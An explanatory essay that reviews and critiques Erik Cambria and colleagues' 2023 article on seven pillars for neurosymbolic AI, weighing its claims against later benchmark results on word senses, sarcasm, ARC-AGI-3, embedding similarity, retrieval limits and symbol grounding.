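# Erik Cambria's "Seven Pillars for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"

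## The article and its case against purely statistical AI

*Seven Pillars for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is an eight-page article that Erik Cambria, Rui Mao, Melvin Chen, Zhaoxia Wang and Seng-Beng Ho published in the November/December 2023 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Cambria, Mao and Chen worked at Nanyang Technological University, Wang at Singapore Management University, and Ho at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research, all in Singapore. Chen is a philosopher and the other four are AI researchers. They call the article a manifesto. It focuses on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, but they expect the same ideas to apply to computer vision, robotics and other fields.

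The article came out about a year after ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict text (pretraining), after which its developers adjust it to answer requests (fine-tuning). The network represents a word or sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space, typically near words used in similar contexts. Researchers call deep learning subsymbolic AI because the individual numbers do not stand for anything a person could name. Symbolic AI, the older tradition, works with explicit concepts, rules and logic that people can read. Cambria and colleagues think it handled meaning better but was neither scalable nor flexible. They favour neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or knowledge bases.

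The seven pillars are the features they want future AI to have:

1. Multidisciplinarity: designers draw on linguistics, psychology, logic, ethics and other fields as well as mathematics.
2. Task decomposition: a system solves the component tasks of a problem separately before it attempts the whole.
3. Parallel analogy: a system keeps several representations of the same problem and switches when one of them fails.
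4. Symbol grounding: symbols connect to the things in the world that they stand for.
5. Similarity measure: a system compares embeddings by more than one kind of similarity, and takes account of the shape of the space they lie in.
6. Intention awareness: a system works out what its users are doing and why.
7. Trustworthiness: people can rely on a system to perform as intended and to avoid harm.

### The diagnosis

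The four-step case for the pillars starts from a diagnosis of what went wrong with AI in the deep learning era.

1. Deep learning removed people from the choice of features. Engineers used to decide by hand which properties of the data a network should use; deep networks learn these from the data.
2. Networks lack the common sense to choose features well. In a system that selects job candidates, a network may treat gender as important simply because most of the successful candidates in its training data were men.
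3. The opacity of deep networks hides the mistake, so nobody can tell that the network chose a wrong feature.
4. People must therefore take charge again, through systems whose outputs and reasoning steps they can read and edit.

Cambria and colleagues call this return an "Anti-Copernican revolution". They argue that deep learning moved humanity out of the centre of machine learning, much as Copernicus moved it out of the centre of the universe, and they want to put it back. The comparison is a little awkward because Copernicus was right about the planets, but their point is about who should be in control. They also coin the term "pareidoliac intelligence", after pareidolia, the habit of seeing faces in clouds or electrical sockets. They use it for research that aims to make a product customers will take to be intelligent, rather than to find out what intelligence consists of.

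The first of the four steps is roughly right about features but too sweeping about everything else. Developers of a deep network still choose its training data, its architecture and the aims of fine-tuning, all of which affect what it learns.

The hiring example does not really depend on deep learning. Suppose an employer uses a simple scoring formula with a dozen hand-picked inputs and fits it to the same records. If gender is one of the inputs, the formula will give men higher scores too. Even if the designer left gender out but included years of unbroken employment, many women who took time off to raise children will get lower scores. The fault lies in the records and in the designer's judgement. Common sense is not much of a safeguard either, since people with plenty of it have long discriminated in hiring.

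An auditor can, however, read the hand-built formula's list of inputs and cross items off. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, where the article overstates its case. Cambria and colleagues write that "we have no way of knowing" when a deep network has picked a bad feature, but an auditor can submit the same application twice with only the gender changed and compare the scores, without looking inside the network. In discussing trustworthiness, they also mention methods for identifying which inputs most affect a model's output, though they admit these are imperfect. The diagnosis is still a good argument for inspecting AI systems and keeping the power to correct them. It is a weaker argument for building them out of symbols, because the four steps do not rule out inspecting a network from outside instead.

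### Did ChatGPT get worse?

The article opens with two complaints about LLMs specifically. One is hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements. The other is that ChatGPT suffers from a "short blanket dilemma", in which its developer, OpenAI, made it worse at tasks it used to do well by improving it on others. The evidence for the second complaint is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks and found some very large changes in GPT-4.

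| Task and measure | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in an interval, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey, questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that combine several facts, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |

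GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction, and its accuracy on the prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the drift to changes in how well the models followed instructions. They had asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about each number. The March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version skipped the steps and answered only yes or no, almost always calling the number composite. The code result was due to formatting marks that the June version put around its programs, which stopped them from running. Once the researchers removed these marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

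Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, had already objected to the first version of the study along these lines. They distinguish a model's capability, which comes from pretraining and stays largely the same, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change a great deal. The first version tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 nearly always answered "composite". Neither model was checking divisors. In their view, the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability.

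The later version of the study, the source of the numbers above, includes 500 composites, and the March model did well on those too. This need not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, including many that are easy to spot because they are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. The March model could probably spot easy composites and guessed at the hard ones.

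The "short blanket" therefore has little support as a claim about ability. Zou himself told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Cambria and colleagues make the same distinction between capability and behaviour as the critics, in close to the same wording and without citing them. Yet they still describe the drift as a loss of accuracy. The drift is a nuisance for anyone who builds a product on a changing model, and it is relevant to trust, but it has no bearing on whether statistical training can produce understanding.

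### The weak spots three years on

The charge of "pareidoliac" intelligence would be hard to test by itself, because a sceptic can dismiss any success as mere appearance. But Cambria and colleagues also list tasks that AI handled badly in 2023, which can be checked against later results: intuitive decision-making, sense disambiguation, sarcasm detection and narrative understanding. They attribute the poor performance to a lack of commonsense and causal reasoning.

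Sense disambiguation means choosing the right dictionary sense of a word in context, such as telling a flu shot from a shot of whisky. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence and a list of definitions to choose from. On the main test set of 4,917 items, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 83.2 at best, about the same as ConSeC, a system built for this one task, which scored 83.0. On a random 400 of those items, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert 91.25. A second expert judged 25 of GPT-4o's 70 mistakes serious, but only 2 of the first expert's 35. In one of GPT-4o's mistakes, a stranger "started to cross the street" and the model chose the sense of jumping in surprise. On a set of especially hard cases, it scored 45.6. When the researchers let models explain a word without a list of definitions, up to 98% of the explanations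 were good.

The article's complaint about word senses still had some merit in 2025, but much less a year later. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored newer models on nearly the same items, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 91.8%. They then asked three lexicographers to review 363 suspicious-looking answers in the official key. The lexicographers changed 211 of them and dropped 56 items as undecidable. In one case, the key labeled the "fields" around an English country church as an open plain, and the lexicographers changed the answer to enclosed farmland. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% against the corrected key.

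Most of this team works for a company that is building a dictionary for language learners, and GPT-5.5 helped pick the items for review, which might have biased the corrections in its favour. But models from other companies gained almost as much, including one released after the items were picked. The best models still score below the experts on the hardest items, which have the finest distinctions between senses. The experts also do not agree well with each other on these items, with an agreement of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

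Rare word senses are a more stubborn problem. In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, Navigli (2026) reports that models tend to fall back on a word's most common meaning, and that in a test of ambiguous words, GPT-4 found a suitable translation for only about 70%. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but Cambria and colleagues had predicted this sort of failure when they wrote that mathematical methods capture the predominant patterns of a language and struggle with its "long tail".

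Sarcasm gives the article better support, though the evidence is older. *Sarc7* (2025) tests whether models can sort sarcastic remarks into seven types, such as deadpan, polite and self-deprecating. The best result was a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.37, from Google's Gemini 2.5. (The score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights each type equally, and has a maximum of 1.) That is low, but the task is hard. Telling a deadpan remark from a brooding one requires a much finer distinction than detecting sarcasm, and people might well disagree about it. On sarcasm detection more broadly, *RAM-SD* (2026) describes LLMs as leading the field but notes that they are sensitive to prompt wording and miss cultural nuances. A survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), concludes that larger models do not automatically understand sarcasm better, particularly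 where it depends on culture or context. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these findings may already be out of date.

The most striking evidence on general reasoning comes from a series of puzzles called ARC. Chen and colleagues used the first set as one of their eight tasks, and GPT-4 solved 27.4% of it in June 2023. The third set, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*, consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The games contain no words, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. They have to work out by experiment what causes what and then reach the goal in few moves. This is fairly close to the causal reasoning that Cambria and colleagues found missing. People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%, and the Foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our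 reach". In May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

By November, AI models had nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for a version of Gemini 4 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The scores depend on the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the test, considers such a setting fair if it is available to every customer and was not made for the test. Smaller models released that autumn mostly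 stayed in single digits. Even on the lower figure, though, the best systems went from almost nothing to well over half in about six months, which makes it hard to maintain that AI cannot do any serious causal reasoning. The games involve no language, so these scores don't measure how well AI understands sarcasm or stories.

One detail in the ARC Prize analysis fits the article's argument fairly well. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a compact notation it invented along the way, and these explicit symbols evidently helped. But the model came up with them itself, whereas Cambria and colleagues expect people to build the symbolic part of a system, and expect deep learning without it to fall short.

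### Later use of the article

Cambria has continued to present the pillars in much the same form. The 2023 list of weak spots reappears in the abstract of *7 Pillars for the Future of AI* (2024), Cambria's invited talk at the LaCATODA workshop, and in *Erik Cambria Seminar*, the MIT Media Lab's announcement of a seminar on 10 June 2025. Both also name two companies that Cambria founded. SenticNet sells sentiment analysis to businesses, and finaXai offers what it calls fully explainable financial insights. The argument against opaque AI therefore also supports the case for Cambria's own products. The article also relies heavily on its authors' earlier work. At least nine of its twenty references are to papers by one or more of the five. Both the commercial interest and the self-citation are reasons to look for independent tests wherever Cambria and colleagues offer their own systems as the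 remedy, though neither makes the argument wrong.

In 2025 *IEEE Intelligent Systems* ran a special issue on explicable AI for affective computing, the study of systems that recognise and respond to emotion. Cambria and Mao were among its editors, and the introduction, Mao, Cambria and colleagues' *Explicable Artificial Intelligence for Affective Computing* (2025), names the seven pillars as its guide. It presents six articles, on subjects from depression to aggressive driving. Judging by their titles in the researchr listing, four build on LLMs: one fine-tunes them to detect depression, one prompts them with worked examples, one uses ChatGPT to produce extra training data, and one, which Wang co-wrote, tests the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for explainable sentiment analysis.

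## Dividing problems and representing them in several ways

Four of the seven pillars are about method, and multidisciplinarity is the broadest. Cambria and colleagues accept that AI algorithms rest on linear algebra, calculus, probability theory and optimisation, but they look to other fields because mathematics handles rare language poorly. Linguistics would supply knowledge of syntax, meaning, sounds and word forms, which they believe most AI researchers have forgotten about since embeddings came along. Semiotics, the study of signs, would help with metaphors, idioms, sarcasm and cultural references, and logic would provide a framework for reasoning and representing knowledge. The remaining fields have more to do with how AI affects people. Psychology should make systems more empathetic, sociology should draw attention to inequality and cultural diversity, the arts should make AI more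 creative and easier to use, and ethics should keep it in line with human values.

The article gives no test for whether a project follows this pillar. Almost any project can claim to be multidisciplinary, even if the linguist it hired made no difference to the system. One test would be to remove whatever the other field contributed and see whether the system gets worse. For example, the designers of a sarcasm detector that uses a theory of irony could compare it with a version that lacks the theory, particularly on rare kinds of sarcasm. This test would work for linguistics, semiotics and logic, which should provide working parts of the system, but not for ethics, whose main contribution might be a reason to abandon the project.

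### The sentiment suitcase

*Sentiment Analysis Is a Big Suitcase* (Cambria, Poria and colleagues, 2017) gives a concrete example of task decomposition. "Suitcase" is a term from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, for an expression into which people pack many different things. Researchers often treat sentiment analysis as sorting text into positive and negative, but the article divides it into at least 15 subtasks in three layers. The syntactics layer cleans up the text, the semantics layer identifies what the words refer to, and the pragmatics layer infers what the writer means by them.

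The table takes a made-up phone review through all 15: "luv the battery life on my new pixel. it died b4 lunch. screen is gr8 tho".

| Layer | Subtask | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactics | Microtext normalisation | Turns "luv", "b4", "gr8" and "tho" into standard English |
| | Sentence boundary disambiguation | Finds three sentences |
| | Part-of-speech tagging | Labels "love" a verb and "screen" a noun |
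| | Text chunking | Groups "my new pixel" into one phrase |
| | Lemmatisation | Reduces "died" to "die" |
| Semantics | Word sense disambiguation | Picks the sense "stop working" for "die" |
| | Concept extraction | Keeps "battery life" together as one concept |
| | Named entity recognition | Identifies "pixel" as a Google phone, not a dot on a screen |
| | Anaphora resolution | Links "it" to the phone |
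| | Subjectivity detection | Removes "it died before lunch" as a plain fact |
| Pragmatics | Personality recognition | Estimates the writer's character traits |
| | Sarcasm detection | Should reverse the meaning of "love" |
| | Metaphor understanding | Interprets the "death" of a phone |
| | Aspect extraction | Finds the two things under review, battery life and screen |
| | Polarity detection | Should rate the battery negative and the screen positive |

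The system misreads the review at subjectivity detection, which filters out factual content so that only opinions reach the later steps. The first sentence is sarcastic because the phone died before lunch, and removing that fact leaves two compliments. Moving sarcasm detection earlier would solve the problem here, and in 2017 Cambria and colleagues did call their order only indicative. They gave the example of lemmatisation turning "Guns N' Roses" into "gun n rose", so a system may have to look for names first. But the best order depends on the text, and a system would need to understand the text fairly well to choose it.

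### Subtasks that networks learn unprompted

The 2023 article argues for decomposition because an undivided model has to solve all these subtasks implicitly, without being trained in them. This is true, but networks are quite good at it. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) examined BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words and judge whether one sentence followed another. They froze the network and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical information from its internal layers. Parts of speech emerged in the earliest layers, followed by phrases, then the roles of the participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Engineers used to arrange these steps by hand in roughly the same order.

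BERT could also revise its earlier decisions. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. After the network identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, they labelled it as an organisation, the sports team. A one-way pipeline would have passed the wrong label on to every later step.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found something similar in DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. They averaged its internal vectors for sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, which leaves mostly the pattern. When they subtracted this average from a sentence's vector, the sentence lost much of its similarity to others with the same grammar. They isolated meaning similarly, by averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing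 the grammar affected the meaning, but removing the meaning hardly affected the grammar. The model had partly separated grammar and meaning, the two layers of the suitcase, without anyone building them in. The researchers needed linguistics to frame their questions, but the model's parts did not come from linguistics.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. For the "promised" type, a probe recovered the right person from Qwen3-14B every time, but the model picked the right paraphrase only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For the "told" type, where the nearest noun is the right answer, the model was correct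 96% of the time. The test is small, the probe score is the best of many, and leading models are much larger than this one. Still, the result supports a weaker form of the article's argument, that a network may solve a subtask internally and then answer with a shortcut.

In other cases the internal steps do affect the answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally identified Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" but replaced the model's internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", it answered "little".

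### Errors across many steps

Dividing a task into more steps creates more chances for error. If each of 15 steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 15 are right is 0.98^15, or about 74%. The final answer may be right more often than that, since a mislabelled adverb seldom changes the verdict on a phone.

The usual reply is that engineers can see where a divided system failed. An engineer who reads the output of each step in the phone review will soon find that the filter removed the crucial sentence. A current LLM would probably get the review right without dividing the task, but when it misreads something, there is no comparable record to inspect. For people who want to keep control of AI, as Cambria and colleagues do, this record is probably the best reason to divide tasks.

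Separate steps also make it possible to correct errors as they occur. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this to a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This version takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could reliably manage five or six disks by themselves. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position.

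For each move, the system sampled answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At one error per thousand moves, roughly the rate for short answers, requiring a three-vote lead gives about a 99.9% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake. A two-vote lead gives only about 35%, and without voting the chance is practically zero. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and it solved the puzzle without a mistake.

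Applying the same formula to the suitcase raises the 74% to about 99.99%, but the formula assumes that errors are random. Errors in the puzzle mostly were. When Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. Even so, one move in the puzzle needed 18 rounds of votes. A model that takes "love the battery life" at face value will probably do so on every attempt, and the mistake will then win the vote.

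The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. Every step is the same kind and has one right answer, and the researchers supplied the strategy in advance. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had LLMs propose ways to split the task and vote on the proposals, which is very different from using a fixed list of 15 subtasks.

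### Switching between representations

Cambria and colleagues complain that engineers always look for the single best way to represent a problem. Minsky's alternative, parallel analogy or "panalogy", is to keep several representations and switch between them. For example, joy and sadness are similar in that both are emotions, but opposite in polarity. "Joyful" and "enjoyment" share a root but are different parts of speech.

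The article also suggests storing the same data in several forms. A knowledge graph might link joy to "emotion" and to "positive". A matrix stores these facts in a grid, with a row for each concept, a column for each possible link, and a 1 wherever the link exists. Embeddings compress each row into a shorter list of numbers, so that concepts with similar links are close together. The graph is better for looking up what a concept is, while embeddings are better for finding similar concepts. But because all three come from the same data, a mistake in the data can appear in all of them, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that the data is correct.

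The article does not explain who or what decides when to switch representations. In the example of joy and sadness, the task determines the choice, since a program that sorts reviews needs polarity from the start. Minsky's idea requires a system to notice that it is failing, which is difficult because a wrong answer often looks like a right one. Sometimes there are outward signs, such as the length of the answer. In the Hanoi experiment, GPT-4.1 mini got about one move in ten wrong when its answer ran past roughly 700 tokens (pieces of words), a hundred times its usual error rate. A system could also run two representations all the time and treat any disagreement as a warning, but it would then need a way to choose between them.

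### Distances that fit the data

Within any one representation, a system still has to judge which things are similar. Cambria and colleagues object that embeddings usually capture a single kind of similarity, based on which words occur together, and that standard similarity measures ignore how the data are distributed.

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity treats each point as an arrow from the origin and compares only the directions, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) count as identical. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the spread of the data, so that a gap counts for less in a direction in which the data vary a lot. The formula is

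d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)),

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each measurement varies and how closely the measurements move together.

Suppose people rate texts for happiness and cheerfulness. Each rating has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A text at (2, 2) is very happy and very cheerful, while a text at (1, −1) is happy but gloomy. The first is farther from the average text in Euclidean distance (2.83 against 1.41) but nearer in Mahalanobis distance (2.05 against 4.47), which accounts for how much the ratings vary in each direction. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where the two ratings agree and only 0.1 across it, so a text that is high on both is fairly ordinary, while a happy but gloomy one is very unusual.

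Mahalanobis distance still measures in straight lines, which doesn't help when the data lie along a curve. For example, the ends of a half-circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the curve. Principal path methods search for a smooth route along the data, through a series of waypoints in data-rich regions. Cambria and colleagues liken this to a train of thought that moves from one concept to a related one.

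The article's list of improved measures contains two slips. Minkowski distance is a family of formulas that includes the Euclidean distance it is supposed to replace, and none of them accounts for the spread of the data. Wasserstein distance compares two distributions by the least effort needed to turn one into the other, as if moving piles of earth. Between two single points it equals the ordinary distance, so it is useful only when each text is represented by a set of vectors.

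The article's point about cosine similarity is better supported. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words in BERT, compared with human judgements. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) then showed that cosine similarity can be arbitrary, using simple linear models that recommend items to users. These models predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

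Two items with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first number by 10 for every item and dividing it by 10 for every user leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it moves the items to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. One common training method allows either version. Steck and colleagues attribute the problem to this freedom rather than to cosine similarity itself, and recommend training the model on cosine similarity from the start or comparing items in the original data. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

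Mahalanobis distance would not be affected by this stretching, because it divides each direction by its spread. This is a point in the article's favour, but the distance can still be useless. In Steck and colleagues' extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, it would put every pair of items equally far apart. It also needs a lot of data, since the covariance matrix of a 1,000-dimensional embedding contains about 500,000 different numbers.

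The article may overstate the need to replace cosine similarity. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) rotate embeddings onto interpretable axes, then split cosine similarity into a sum with one term per axis. In principle, joy and sadness could then be similar on an emotion axis and opposite on a polarity axis within a single embedding.

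### What one vector can hold

Recent work on search engines suggests that the number of dimensions is often a bigger problem than the choice of distance. Many search engines represent each document as one vector and the query as another, then return the k nearest documents. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents such a search can return. Each set needs its own region of query vectors, and only so many regions fit into the space. If the wanted documents must be closer to the query than the others by a reasonable margin, a search that can return any 1,000 out of 10 million documents needs at least 4,257 dimensions. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026)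 adds that with too few dimensions, accuracy on whether A is closer to B than to C can fall to chance.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results.

Too few dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed and calculated a good query vector for each question directly. With a plain dot product, these vectors found more than 95% of the right documents on nearly all the datasets. Real models, which must work out the query vector from the question's words, rarely found more than half. After training on LIMIT questions, one model answered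 those questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. The difficulty was in turning the question into the right vector, which a better distance formula would probably not fix.

Changing the representation helped much more. A model that keeps many vectors per text instead of one found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT questions, and *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) argues for this approach in general. A measure like Wasserstein distance also starts to make sense when each text has many vectors.

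LIMIT provides some evidence for parallel analogy as well. BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, got a nearly perfect score where the embeddings failed. Weller and colleagues also replaced the words in a 46-document version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by 89% and that of a leading embedding model by 39%, which left BM25 behind most of the embedding models. A search engine with both methods could do well on either version if it switched between them at the right time. It would have to start with keywords, because a keyword search that finds no matching words has obviously failed, while an embedding search always returns the nearest documents, even if they are irrelevant.

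## Connecting words to the world and to people's intentions

An embedding can place "spectacles" close to "glasses" even if the model has no experience of actual glasses. Cambria and colleagues think computer scientists rely on embeddings because there is no better way to connect words to things. Cambria and colleagues call making this connection "symbol grounding" and consider it the central pillar of the seven. People understand a word partly through their experience of what it refers to, and computers have no such experience.

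The term comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning for the computer itself, and not just for the people who read them. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar words. An adult might still work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient languages, by drawing on a first language and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Nobody could learn a first language this way, and Harnad thought the task of a purely symbolic program was closer to that.

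Harnad's solution was to ground a small set of words in perception and build the rest from them. A child learns to recognise horses by picking out features that horses have and donkeys lack, and learns to recognise stripes the same way. A child who then hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes can identify one on first sight, because "zebra" is grounded through "horse" and "stripes".

Harnad proposed neural networks as the mechanism for learning these features. He saw them as part of the solution to a problem that arose in symbolic AI, which is hard to reconcile with Cambria and colleagues' claim that symbolic AI was better at grounding. Symbolic AI did have the advantage of stating the links between concepts explicitly, but that is different from grounding them.

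### What language models know about apples

Cambria and colleagues give the example of the word "apple", which people associate with a colour, taste, texture and smell. They claim that AI cannot grasp this richness of meaning without sensory experience. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They took about 4,442 English words that people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales, rated by 829 people, covered general qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. The other eleven, rated by 3,500 people, covered how strongly people experience the thing through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers then gave the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on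 text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had trained on text and images.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no sign that the models did worse. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. They suggest that people may seldom describe movements in writing, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

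The overall trend supports the article, but all six good results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. The table shows the gap between model-to-person and person-to-person agreement, in standard deviations, for the four senses in the apple example. A negative number means the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
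| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |

Training on images may explain some of GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 also nearly closed the gap on taste, which has almost no correlation with vision in the human ratings. The companies publish too little about their training for anyone to separate the effect of images from that of other changes.

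The ratings also measure a fairly narrow ability, that of judging which senses matter for which things. A model that gives "apple" a high score for taste has the information that people taste apples, but may have nothing corresponding to the taste itself. A person born without a sense of smell could fill in the smell column quite well. If grasping the richness of "apple" requires sensory experience, the article is right almost by definition, and no questionnaire could show otherwise. If judging which senses matter is enough, GPT-4 was already close to human level.

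### From "bought" to BUY

Cambria and colleagues' remedy is neurosymbolic. Their main example is SenticNet, Cambria's commonsense knowledge base and system for detecting sentiment in text, which processes words in three steps:

1. Linguistic analysis reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma. "Bought" becomes "buy" and "purchasing" becomes "purchase".
2. Neural networks group lemmas of similar meaning under a conceptual primitive, a basic concept that replaces them all. "Buy" and "purchase" both become BUY(x), where x is the thing someone buys.
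3. Logic defines the primitive in terms of more basic ones. BUY consists of GET and GIVE, which in turn consist of transfers of ownership.

Cambria, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SenticNet 8*, spell out the last step as a double transfer. If Ann buys a bicycle from Ben, it looks like this:

| | Ann owns | Ben owns |
|---|---|---|
| Before | the money | the bicycle |
| After | the bicycle | the money |

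A program could use this definition to work out that Ben can no longer lend the bicycle, and that "Ben sold Ann a bicycle" describes the same event. The definition is the same whether the original sentence was in English or Chinese.

However, the second step can lose important differences. The 2023 article puts "shopping for" in the BUY group, but a person can shop for a car without buying one. A program that applied the definition would still record a sale.

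Cambria, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SenticNet 7*, explain where such groups come from. They used XLNet, a language model, to find words that could replace a target word in a sentence. A candidate scored well if it was similar to the target, fitted the context, and kept the sentence's meaning much the same. The score is the product of three cosine similarities, a measure that the 2023 article calls very basic. Since "accepted the job" and "rejected the job" fit the same contexts, a further step separates words by their links to 24 emotions in ConceptNet, a crowdsourced network of commonsense facts. The groups therefore come from patterns in text and facts that people typed in, not from observing purchases.

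By Harnad's standard, the third step doesn't ground the symbols either. SenticNet 7 defines MURDER as KILL(PERSON), KILL as DEACTIVATE(LIFE), DEACTIVATE as TERMINATE(PROCESS), and TERMINATE as the change from existing to not existing. These definitions are very well organised, but like a dictionary's, they end in more symbols. The zebra definition, by contrast, works because the child has seen horses and stripes.

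The best reply is probably that nobody can see ownership anyway, since a stolen bicycle looks just like a bought one. Ownership is a social fact, and much of the evidence for it is in records. If a shop linked BUY to its stock and payment systems, a program could check whether the bicycle had left the stock and the money had arrived. BUY would then connect to something other than more definitions, at least within that shop. SenticNet's definitions do not include such a link, but stating clearly what a purchase changes would make one easier to add.

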